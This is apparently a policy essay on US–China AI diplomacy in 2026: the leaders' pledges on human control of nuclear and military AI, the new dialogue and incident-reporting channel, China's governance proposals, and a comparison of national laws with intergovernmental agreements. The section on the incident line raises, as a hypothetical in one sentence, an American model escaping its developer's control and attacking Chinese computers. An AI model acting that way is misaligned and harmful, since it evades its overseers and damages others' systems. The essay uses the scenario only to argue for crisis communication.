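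### From nuclear weapons to an incident line

The two governments began with a promise about nuclear weapons. Meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, but did not provide for inspections. Both governments gave up little, since neither was known to want an AI system to make that decision. Even so, Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launches, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

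MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that talks on AI itself had already stalled at a 2024 meeting in Geneva. Two years later, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were weighing new official talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had written on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

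When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They appear to have left out the most contentious issue, export controls on chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the omission partly to Beijing, which needed American chips less as its own industry grew.

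Both governments had reasons to talk that did not depend on trust. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organization, pointed out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. A criminal could use either country's models against banks in both. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials gave a more competitive reason, that the talks could show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Because this argument is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to share less.

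China and the US held the first session of their dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This put AI before senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a more modest dialogue in which experts would join senior officials to exchange technical practices, without negotiating over export controls.

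Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

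An incident line between Washington and Beijing would not slow the race, but it could prevent a disaster if, for example, an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two sides should get used to such contact beforehand. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

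Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That comes closer to restraint, because both governments could later require models to pass the same tests before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

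Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. In September both governments had published the same commitments, so the November pledge is weaker evidence than those of what Beijing has accepted. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

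Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the pledge unclear. A drone could not choose its own targets if humans must be involved in every military decision that AI makes, but it might be allowed to if the pledge rules out autonomy only in major actions. Either way, this is the easiest kind of promise for two leaders to make, because they command their militaries and don't need a law or any lab's consent.

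The pledge did not interrupt the competition. A new American rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers took effect on the day of the meeting. When Bessent announced the pledge in an interview, he also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

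### Beijing's plans for global rules

China has proposed more international governance of AI than the United States wants. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping them under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai.

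The proposals combine safety with access to technology. To accept them in full, Washington would have to give up its export controls, its main means of slowing China down. Beijing would give up much less, since the initiative sets no limit on how capable a model may be and does not let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers. A country that is behind also benefits from rules that spread the leader's knowledge. Beijing's concern for safety may still be sincere, but it has not yet offered a limit that would hold its own labs back much.

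EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the idea of global AI rules on the day he met Xi. For now, agreements between the two governments seem more likely than a global body with power over both.

### The two channels on five points

The table compares a government that restrains its own labs with two governments that try to restrain each other.

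| | Commercial channel | State channel |
|---|---|---|
| How many must agree | United States: Congress and the president; China: the party leadership | At least Washington and Beijing |
| Legal means | Laws, fines, orders, purchasing rules | Promises that no court can enforce |
| Speed | Days for an order, months or years for an American law | Four months from agreeing to talk to the first session |
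| Durability | High for a law, low for an American executive order | As long as both leaders want it |
| Visibility to rivals | Fairly high in the United States, lower in China | High for large data centers, low for training and military AI |

A law can bind labs without their consent, while a voluntary pause requires every lab near the frontier to agree. An agreement between two governments would involve fewer parties, but either government could block it, and other countries would have to join if they built frontier labs of their own.

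The penalties show the legal difference. The European Commission can fine a lab or order it to withdraw a model, whereas if Beijing never used the incident line, Washington could complain, retaliate or stop using it too.

The state channel has also been less reliable. After Geneva, the two governments held no further AI dialogue until September 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could strain relations again. American state laws on AI, by contrast, have so far survived attempts in Congress to override them.

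Rivals can see a lab's products better than a government's plans. US government testers can download and test China's open-weight models, and Chinese officials can use most American models or read about them. Neither government can examine the other's classified systems this way. Some large-scale plans would still be hard to hide. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, as a state-led rush to AGI would probably require.

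State pressure has already undone restraint by companies. The Defense Department replaced Anthropic when it refused two military uses, and Trump put off a voluntary review of new models because he didn't want to lose the lead over China. A national law would be harder to override, but its opponents would argue that it threatened that lead each time a strong Chinese model appeared.

Commercial pressure can also undo agreements between governments. American controls kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese labs rented them in other countries from data center owners who wanted the business. A joint limit on training would have to cover rented chips too, and the data center owners would lose customers by enforcing it.
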